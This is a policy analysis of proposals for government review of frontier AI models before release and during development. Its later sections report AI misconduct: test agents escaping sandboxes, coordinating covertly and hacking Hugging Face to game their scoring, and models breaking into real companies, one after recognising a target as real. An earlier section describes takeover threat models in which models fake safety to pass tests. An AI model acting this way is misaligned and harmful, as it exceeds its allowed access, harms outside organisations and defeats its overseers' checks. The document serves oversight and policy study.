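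The plan creates no duties for models that stay inside the company. Ball and Frazier observed that developers understand what their models can do "weeks or months" before defenders get a chance to prepare, which is close to AFPI's premise. Yet their plan would give defenders only the last two or three weeks. The legal test for CISA's help also suits a launch better than an internal model, because a planned mass release makes an incident look imminent. That would be harder to argue for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

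Voluntary testing still slows down the companies that take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who defended a draft of the executive order with a 90-day window, accepted that a participating company would ship later than one that stayed out. The final order cut the window to at most 30 days (R&D World, *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*). Writing 17 days before the export controls on Anthropic, Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the delay was worthwhile because, without a settled process, a White House under pressure would improvise one after the first serious scare.

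### Compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI proposed a compulsory version on 2 June. Once CAISI had the staff and skills, the law would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

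Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined this plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank. Khan concluded that the plan's "mandatory" requirement is closer to "advisory," because a developer that disagreed with CAISI could publish its reasons and launch anyway. Public criticism and the threat of lawsuits might be enough to restrain developers in ordinary cases, but liability cannot undo a biological attack. The deadline weakens the plan further, because a model goes through automatically if CAISI runs late, which is most likely when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

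OpenAI went further on internal models than most other supporters of release-point review. It concedes in its blueprint that "deployment-triggered evaluations alone" may not show the government how capabilities are developing. The blueprint would therefore require periodic assessments of the leading developers, covering their most capable internally deployed models, their security, and how much AI is speeding up their research. Private assessors certified by CAISI would carry them out. Khan pointed out that this industry of assessors barely exists and would take years to build, and that the government could probably do the job sooner itself, since there are about five frontier developers.

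### A power to block

Sexton, writing for the center-left think tank Third Way on 20 August, wanted an independent evaluator to decide before each launch whether the model was safe to release. A company could not release a model that failed. Decisions would be temporary and reversible where possible, the public would see as much of the reasoning as practical, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first.

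Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could vet the models. CAISI has easier access to classified information, but leaving the decision to a government agency risks delays and White House interference. Private auditors would be further from politics, but they could approve models without real scrutiny because the developers would pay them. Sexton mainly criticized the two leading bills in Congress for not requiring anyone to decide, before a launch, whether to block the model.

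Sexton denied wanting to give the government a standing veto, saying that it already has one in practice. The White House disputes this. When it lifted the restrictions on GPT-5.6, an official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). But Fortune (2026) had reported that the government approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 from names OpenAI submitted. Sexton's proposal would replace this kind of bargaining with a published standard, though it would still let the evaluator say no.

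Sexton wanted evaluations to run "throughout the development" of a model as well as after release. But the requirement would cover companies "looking to release" frontier models in the United States, so it apparently wouldn't apply to a company with no such plans. The memo also sets no limit on what a company may do internally with a model that fails.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, takes a similar position on this point. It would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments and fine repeat offenders on a rising scale tied to their global revenue. Developers would also have to secure their whole development environment and publish regular reports on their overall risks, and both requirements could apply to unreleased models.

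### The objection that delay widens the gap

When the government restricted GPT-5.6, the AI commentator Andrew Curran predicted that developers would keep training at the same speed even if their launches were delayed, and that the gap between their internal models and the public's would "steadily widen." Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Curran's post in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*.

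Suppose a company releases each model two months after it finishes training. If review adds a month and the company keeps training at its old pace, the public will be three months behind the company instead of two. That gap will stay at three months for later models unless reviews get longer. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made much the same correction to Curran. The gap in capability could still grow, because models improve more in three months when progress is faster.

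*Beware delaying public deployment* turned this into an argument about catastrophe, in which an AI system takes power from humans or helps a small group seize it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote the paper while GPT-5.6 was still restricted.

In one scenario, a company uses its newest model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor, which the company then releases. If the successor can take over and has that goal, it does so then. Otherwise, the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats. Because the disaster follows a release, a check just before release seems like the right defense. By then, however, the earlier model has already shaped its successor's goals, and a successor capable of taking over may be able to pass the tests by pretending to be safe, or to outmaneuver the people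 trying to restrain it. It might also escape, or someone might steal it. Competition would also put pressure on the company to launch.

On this view, delaying only a model's release does not slow the dangerous stage, and it removes some of the protection that openness gives. The public and outside researchers have less time to understand what is coming, and the few people with access to the best model gain power over everyone else. Giving the model to selected partners loses most of the benefits of openness. The argument is therefore for delaying release only if development and internal deployment slow down too, because the delay would then provide more time without giving the company a longer private lead.

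In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described how such a slowdown could work. Under one option, companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. The public would then usually get a model before the company could use it to build the next one. The group calls this a "negative internal-public gap." Auditors would need enough access to a company's internal work to tell when a model was helping with AI research.

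The original objection was tentative, raising the possibility that the policies it criticized would do more harm than good, but with the caveat "far from confident." The objection also depends on a forecast that AI will soon do most AI research by itself. A reader who doubts that forecast can still worry about secrecy and concentrated power, but has less reason to think that review at release comes too late.

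### How defenders can reply

The government's holds in June were short. Users had Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after the export controls began (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*), and GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after its limited preview (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #77*). The longest delay cited in the objection is for Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February and still had not released four months later, but that delay was mostly Anthropic's own choice. The essay *Model access for third parties* raised the possibility that the Mythos generation would be the last that companies released widely. The return of Fable 5 and the launch of GPT-5.6 in July at least showed that government intervention need not keep such models from the public for long.

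Some of the review can also overlap with work the company has to do anyway. Mowshowitz called the first few weeks mostly "free" for this reason, but warned that delays of several months would reduce the American lead. Fortune reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing on GPT-5.6 before the full launch. But OpenAI had not wanted a limited preview, so at least part of the wait was a real delay.

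This reply works much better for a review with a firm deadline than for one that can end in a veto. The automatic permission that Khan criticized in OpenAI's plan also limits how much the review can widen the gap. Under Sexton's plan, a model that fails could stay inside the company indefinitely while staff use it to build its successor, which is what the AI Futures Project fears. A supporter of a veto could answer by proposing to restrict internal use of failed models too. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the government go to court to halt development, internal deployment or outside use when other safeguards fail. That would meet the objection, but it would give the government power over much more than release.

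Defenders can also say that their main aim is to stop people from misusing models in the next few weeks or months. The AI Futures Project's author accepts that delaying release probably helps with this, but thinks the effect becomes unclear over the following years and probably harmful in the long run. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which danger matters more. A few weeks' warning is valuable to a hospital with unpatched software, even if it does nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

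Release also helps competitors, including Chinese ones, who can use a public model in their own research or distill it. The author considers this plausibly the largest downside of releasing models, though probably smaller than the benefits. Someone more concerned about competition with China could reasonably conclude that it outweighs the benefits and welcome a short delay.

Lastly, release-point review could make a broader review easier to introduce later. The author accepts that delaying releases might be a useful step toward slowing development, and asks people who support it for that reason to admit this, at least to themselves. Officials who had tested several models before launch would be better prepared to test one earlier. But companies that accepted a review only because it was limited to releases would have good reason to resist extending it.

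## The case against government review of model development

Few critics of government review want officials to ignore frontier models. Loesel would keep voluntary testing by CAISI, and so would Dean Ball, co-author of the "kick the tires" plan. But when Executive Order 14409 appeared four weeks after that plan, Ball called it a small-to-medium mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime."

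Other reactions that week were mixed. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thought the order might improve on informal bargaining but worried that it lacked deadlines. Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomed the order but wanted a civilian agency in charge. James Freeman, a Wall Street Journal columnist, regretted that President Trump was turning away from deregulation. Earlier, when the order appeared to have been abandoned, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had agreed with Ball that its scheme was probably worse than nothing.

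These critics were all assessing a voluntary review tied to release. Some of their objections become stronger if review extends to development, but much depends on whether officials could stop a model or only examine it.

### Delay and competition with China

At the end of June, the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. A delayed launch costs a developer revenue that could pay for the next model, and customers who can't get the American model may choose a Chinese one. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) accept that some government review will probably be necessary, but they also think a licensing regime could stifle the industry, especially if its standards are unknown and its legal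 authority is contested.

A short review before release mostly delays sales. The developer can keep training its next model, and Chinese companies have to wait longer to distill the current one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had resisted the order, but said cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 would let companies comply without delaying launches. That is true only if a company has a month of other work before partners get the model. Chilson also pointed out that officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for giving their views on trusted partners once the 30 days are over.

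The burden of a review during development depends on how strict the review is. A monthly report, or a test of a model that staff already use, takes some engineers' time while training continues. If a company needed approval before training, expensive chips could sit idle and every later model might start late. The objection about China is strongest against this kind of approval. It doesn't apply to AFPI's three options, because none of them includes a power to block, but it does apply to the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the inputs the company uses to develop them.

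Hammond raised a different commercial worry, that having a spy agency review models before release could reduce trust in American AI in Europe and elsewhere. AFPI's proposal would probably make this worse, because it would have the National Security Agency use the best unreleased models as well as test them. A foreign bank might reasonably wonder what the agency had done with a model before the bank could buy it. Testing by CAISI would be easier to explain to such a customer.

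### The advantage to large companies

The usual argument that regulation protects established companies fits the present framework poorly. It holds that a large developer can assign lawyers, engineers and staff with security clearances to a government review, while a startup may have none to spare. But a startup well behind the frontier has nothing to submit, and the framework reportedly exempts open models, so the direct costs fall on the largest companies.

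Smaller companies have a better complaint, which is that they lack information about the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, since officials had previewed the rules with selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source ones. A growing company therefore can't easily tell when it will come under review. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that even a frontier developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the classified criteria, and that nobody outside government gets the usual chance to comment on them.

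Early access to models is valuable too. De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organizations had it in early August, although the government had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy called this "industrial policy without accountability." A security company on the list can find flaws with a model that its competitors can't buy access to. Chilson was also concerned about officials picking winners and losers.

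Reviewing models during development would impose more costs on small companies before they earn any revenue. AFPI's trigger applies even to companies far behind their rivals, so Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, would have to host testers and file reports while its competitors paid for the same work out of sales. A threshold set at the frontier would exempt most small developers, and the rest could probably afford the review, since a frontier training run costs far more than hosting a few testers.

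### Political leverage

Loesel's main fear is that officials who can hold up revenue from a finished model can demand concessions from its developer. They might start by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons. A later administration might ask a developer to explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy, which would also raise First Amendment questions. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, said the order's vague criteria and the government's role in choosing partners could let the executive use its discretion against companies.

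The critics can point to several events in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over the company's limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In June Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

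CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model only days before the export controls took it offline. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence and that the outcome depended on a contest among people who had influence with the president. Sexton noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but that the administration responded to it very differently, and asked whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic.

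The evidence is not enough to show that the controls were a punishment. Officials also held back OpenAI's next model two weeks later, and Bessent was among those who pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access. But personal relationships mattered more than they should in a security review.

The best reply to Loesel is that this leverage came from export controls, which the government would still have if it stopped reviewing models. A review with published rules could limit how officials use that leverage. De Mooy proposes a time limit on review, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes and give written reasons, and the company could appeal to another government authority.

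Earlier review would not always give the government more leverage over companies. If a company only has to show officials an internal model, and doesn't need their permission to continue, the officials have less to bargain with than if they could delay a launch. If they could stop training, however, they could influence what a company researches and how it builds its models. Outsiders would also find this influence harder to notice. OpenAI's customers knew that the government had asked for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, but they wouldn't know if it had stopped a model they had never heard of. De Mooy's deadline would also need adapting, since an unreleased model may have no planned launch. The rule would have to let training or internal use continue once the deadline passed.

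Early review could also fail because developers fear officials. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a developer who finds dangerous biological capabilities in its next model might hesitate to tell an administration that reacts unpredictably. Before release, officials would not yet have seen the product, so they would depend heavily on the company's candor.

### From a voluntary scheme to a license

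Loesel cites China as a warning that registration can turn into licensing. In 2022, the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023, it required public generative AI services to register and undergo security assessments, and regulators later began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology.

China required companies to register from the start, so its history offers little evidence about whether a voluntary scheme will become compulsory. China's scheme is closer to the compulsory version of AFPI's third option, under which companies would report on their undisclosed models. Those reports would give the government a list of the models it might later decide to license.

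More direct evidence comes from Washington. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called for a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before release. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, stressed that companies wanting federal business would need to join the "voluntary" framework. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview of GPT-5.6 but, as Stratfor reported, objected to making such a process "the long-term default."

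Sacks conceded that bureaucratic mission creep is always a danger, but he trusted Trump and the order's language against licensing to prevent it. Neither would protect companies under a later president, who could replace the order.

The Super Intelligence Force was created to carry out a voluntary accord that six companies signed. By early December, about three months after the signing, it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Proposals in Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system that would require approval before release and in effect formalize what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release, and would let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably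 dangerous.

The critics were therefore right about the direction of policy, but the voluntary scheme may not have caused the change. The summer's reports of experimental agents escaping their tests would have produced calls for legislation even without the June order. A statute can also include limits and rights of appeal, which an informal White House request lacks. Neither bill is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

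### CAISI's money and staff

According to Third Way's Sexton, CAISI has a budget of about $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. Transformer reports that Congress appropriated $10 million for the year and that a federal technology fund lent another $10 million over two years. CNN's Hadas Gold reported in August, in *'It feels like early COVID'*, that the agency has roughly 30 employees.

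Britain's AI Security Institute has about three times as many staff as CAISI. Its funding is almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer, and about eight times according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The estimates differ mainly because the Associated Press counts only CAISI's $10 million a year. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

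The difference seems to affect results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately. But the British findings at least show that a larger public body can find vulnerabilities in American models.

CAISI has difficulties besides money. Hadas Gold reported that in May the White House had it delete the announcement of its new testing agreements, and later told it to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. In June officials told it to pause public reports of its model reviews while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials wanted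 the National Security Agency to take over testing. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

By autumn the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In November the center still had no permanent director, and former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

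The shortage matters more for review during development, because testers would have more versions of each model to examine and would have to repeat some tests as training changed what the model could do. Sexton notes that AFPI, which wants earlier review, has also called for a CAISI budget of $100 million a year. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million, because a procedural rule stopped members from proposing more.

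This is a good reason not to give CAISI compulsory duties it can't perform, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because a weak testing agency doesn't keep the government out of AI. Officials intervened in June anyway, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that in future crises, a lack of civilian expertise will make it easiest for the government to turn to intelligence agencies or the military, or to impose outright bans.

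### Secret rules

Three sources told Axios that the White House had decided to share details of the August framework for testing AI models only with participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). More than a month later, CBS News reported that the framework was still hidden "as concerns about threats mount."

Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued for the records. In September the government released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out, according to the AI researcher Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). About the only thing Marcus learned from them was that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

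Congress also has little information. The June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative arm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, argued that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

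The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, and some questions might help an attacker. Hammond and De Mooy both accept this. But companies routinely publish their models' scores on dangerous tasks without revealing the tasks. De Mooy proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger review, along with yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Hammond suggested that the National Security Agency build a private test to which anyone could submit a model, and that CAISI do most of the remaining work.

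Secrecy causes more trouble the earlier review begins. Ball pointed out that most employees at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered. A company can ask before a launch, but during development its engineers would have to judge for themselves when a partly trained model had met criteria they weren't allowed to see. The government also could hardly announce that it had restricted an undisclosed model without revealing that the model existed.

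The Federation of American Scientists proposed two fixes in October. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the government's evaluation standards. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organization performs, after consulting the National Security Agency and the agency that defends civilian networks.

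The published criteria would do much to address the complaints about favoritism. The outside assessors would help reduce technical errors but do less to limit political influence. The National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already funds much of their work, so they would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but not of the government. The federation concedes that another layer of assessment would take extra time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have the staff and facilities. Both changes could apply equally to review during development, though the partner criteria would matter only once a company was ready to share a model.

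### Whether government access makes models easier to steal

Every person or computer with access to an undisclosed model, including a government tester, gives a thief another target. The person who leaked access to xAI's internal models in 2025 worked for the government. Government review could therefore add to the risk of theft by foreign states, which is one of AFPI's reasons for wanting officials to see these models.

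The risk depends on the kind of access. If testers send questions to a model running on the company's own computers, the weights stay there. An intruder who stole a tester's login could use the model, but the company could log the activity and cut it off. If an agency runs the model on its own classified network, it needs a copy of the weights, and anyone who steals that copy can keep using the model indefinitely. AFPI wants security agencies to use these models regularly, and perhaps on secret work, which would make such copies more likely than a short test would.

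Losing the versions without safeguards, which developers may give CAISI, would do the most harm. The test results need protection too, since a list of a model's most dangerous abilities could help even an attacker who doesn't have the model.

The June order addresses some of this by making government access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection," according to the text in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. But outsiders can't judge whether these protections are adequate, because any detailed rules would be in the unpublished framework.

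Testing can cause accidents as well as leaks. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them, and Hadas Gold reported that AI testing still lacks safety standards comparable to those for handling viruses or radioactive material. Government testers who ask a model to attack a practice network run the same kind of risk as company staff. More testers running more attacks would add to that risk unless they isolated the models better than developers do.

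These dangers also exist at release, but earlier access increases them. Before release, only a small group may know that a model exists, so each added official is a larger share of the people who could reveal it. Once about 100 outside organizations have a model, a few more testers make little difference. Earlier access would also last longer, perhaps months instead of the 30 days in the order.

Officials could reduce the risk of theft by evaluating models at the companies, as the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would, instead of having companies send copies to the government. Evaluators inside a company could also check its defenses against theft, which the company might otherwise overstate. If the government took its own copies, it would have to show that it could protect them better than the developer does.

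## Whether the danger begins before release

The case for earlier review depends on whether a model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it. Until the summer of 2026, the evidence was mostly forecasts. Then, between 21 July and 5 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organizations' computer systems.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

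Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its own models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, with each copy using software tools to work through its task alone. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability.

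According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, agents reached the internet on 8 July through flaws in software that OpenAI used in its research environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The damage was therefore limited, but an intruder with the same access to a hospital's network could have done far more.

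At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the agents' records. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI said the agents attacked to find answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. On either account, nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

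A research model that only a few OpenAI staff used did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The two models were similar in size, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work well with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was on public sale by the time OpenAI disclosed the incident.

### Who noticed and who was told

OpenAI missed several earlier signs. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to the hacking test, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the shared software offline, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the software and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the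 internet again the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. When it told the public on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about other suspicious activity led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it matched credentials they had collected to those stolen from Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, a week after the attack had ended.

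Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to a White House official in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). It is less clear what OpenAI itself told the government. Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked the company whether it had informed law enforcement or any government agency, and complained in September that its reply did not name any. Neither account suggests that officials knew of the escapes in May or June.

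OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the incident. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says there are no federal requirements to report internal models or incidents involving them. It also says the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois law.

### What OpenAI concluded

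OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorization. It acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It attributed the behavior to a combination of three factors: some of the test's tasks may have been impossible (no model had ever solved 198 of the 898), the agents could work on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

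Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI found cases in which a model earned a reward for breaking out of its assigned environment to finish a task, which would have encouraged it to do so again. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

The company also reran the hacking test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. This helps explain why a model can be more dangerous before release than after, even if its underlying abilities stay the same.

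OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood's review stopped at 13 July and did not cover the first message boards in May. Casar objected that OpenAI had chosen the investigators, given them six days of supervised access and withheld some of the models' output. Still, Hugging Face's separate investigation supports the central facts of the intrusion, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failures.

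### Whether earlier review would have stopped it

Review tied to release would not have covered the research model. OpenAI had no plans to give it to partners, so the 30-day window in the June executive order would never have begun. The August framework seems no better suited to the case because, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, it encouraged companies to share covered models as close to public release as possible.

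If only release triggered review, whether a model was reviewed would depend largely on the company's stated plans. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the research model a "pre-release model." A week later it said the model was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. The first description would suggest a future review and the second would rule one out, although the model was the same.

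GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case for people who want review at release. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 in June, before its partners received it, but this did not prevent agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards from joining the attack in July. Officials who review the public version learn little about what the company may do with the same model in a test environment.

Review at the end of training would have applied to the research model, but it would probably not have prevented the attack. Agents were already trying to escape their environments during training runs in May. The end of training is also hard to date, since OpenAI did not stop all training related to the model until 25 July. AFPI's trigger is a score on hacking tests that matches or beats the company's best. But a company has to run hacking tests to find out whether a model meets that trigger, and the agents broke into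 Hugging Face during such a test.

Government testers given access to the finished model would have learned that it was very good at hacking, which OpenAI already knew. To prevent the attack, officials would have had to inspect the sandbox or learn about the earlier escapes, and then persuade or order OpenAI to stop testing. AFPI's proposed monthly reports could have covered weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, but by early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board, so a report written then might have left it out.

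Earlier review would have had a better chance of shortening the episode. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems, but OpenAI's agents remained active for another week. On 19 July they gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A federal office that knew which companies were running hacking tests, and had seen Hugging Face's report, might have called OpenAI on 16 or 17 July. But someone would have had to connect the report to the tests quickly, and the companies themselves didn't do so until 20 July.

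The clearest effect of review would have been that officials learned sooner that the model existed. If companies had been required to report escapes from a test environment, officials would have learned more, and as early as 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Covino and colleagues propose standard reporting of such incidents. They also want the government to clarify that the June order's voluntary framework applies once a company starts using a model internally.

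### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behavior. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which the company's models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organizations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

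The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional target, and they treated real computers as part of the exercise.

The three models behaved differently when they found evidence that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but continued, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 considered early on that the targets might be real, but dismissed the possibility. It published malicious software that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The newest, an internal research model, searched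 about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped, but warned that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to models pursuing their own aims. That seems fair for most of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it had recognized as real.

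A government test after training would not have prevented these incidents. Officials were among the first outside users of Mythos, but they could not have learned from examining the model that a contractor's practice network was open to the internet. Inspecting the test environment might have revealed this. Reviewers who read the logs could also have found the earliest incident months sooner, since Anthropic needed only about a day once it looked.

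Anthropic, like OpenAI, has been unclear about what it told the government. In its reply to Congress, the company did not say whether it had disclosed such events to any government body, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

### Meta's incident and AFPI's count

On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another organization's service during a hacking test. Irregular had again left internet access open by mistake, and said it was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report by The Information, whose sources said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the internal environment of the company it entered.

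Reviewing the finished model would have helped no more here than in Anthropic's case. The fault lay with a contractor that served at least two frontier developers, so one check of its test environment could have protected both companies' models. None of AFPI's July options includes checks on contractors. In a letter to Meta, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked whether the company had told any federal agency and, if so, when and what it had said. She also asked how the safety controls on models used inside Meta differ from those on the versions sold to customers.

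In its September report, the America First Policy Institute said that agents from the three companies had "autonomously hacked out" of their containers and attacked at least 10 other companies. OpenAI's agents did hack their way out, but Anthropic's and Meta's models used connections that people had left open. The companies' disclosures describe serious break-ins at five organizations: Hugging Face, the three in Anthropic's review and the one in Meta's. The institute's count presumably also includes services where agents only used a customer's exposed login, or systems that installed the malicious software. Even five break-ins show that models can harm outsiders before anyone outside the company uses them.

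### How far internal models are ahead

AFPI's July paper estimated that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Dates from this year suggest the figure is plausible but that cases vary widely. Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about 15 weeks before it released Fable 5, the version with guardrails, to the public. At OpenAI, an internal model related to Astra, its next planned release, was running tests on 19 July. Astra was still unreleased on 26 August, more than five weeks later, while OpenAI reassessed its safety practices. Both gaps include delays that the companies chose for safety reasons, and OpenAI had trained the internal model differently from Astra.

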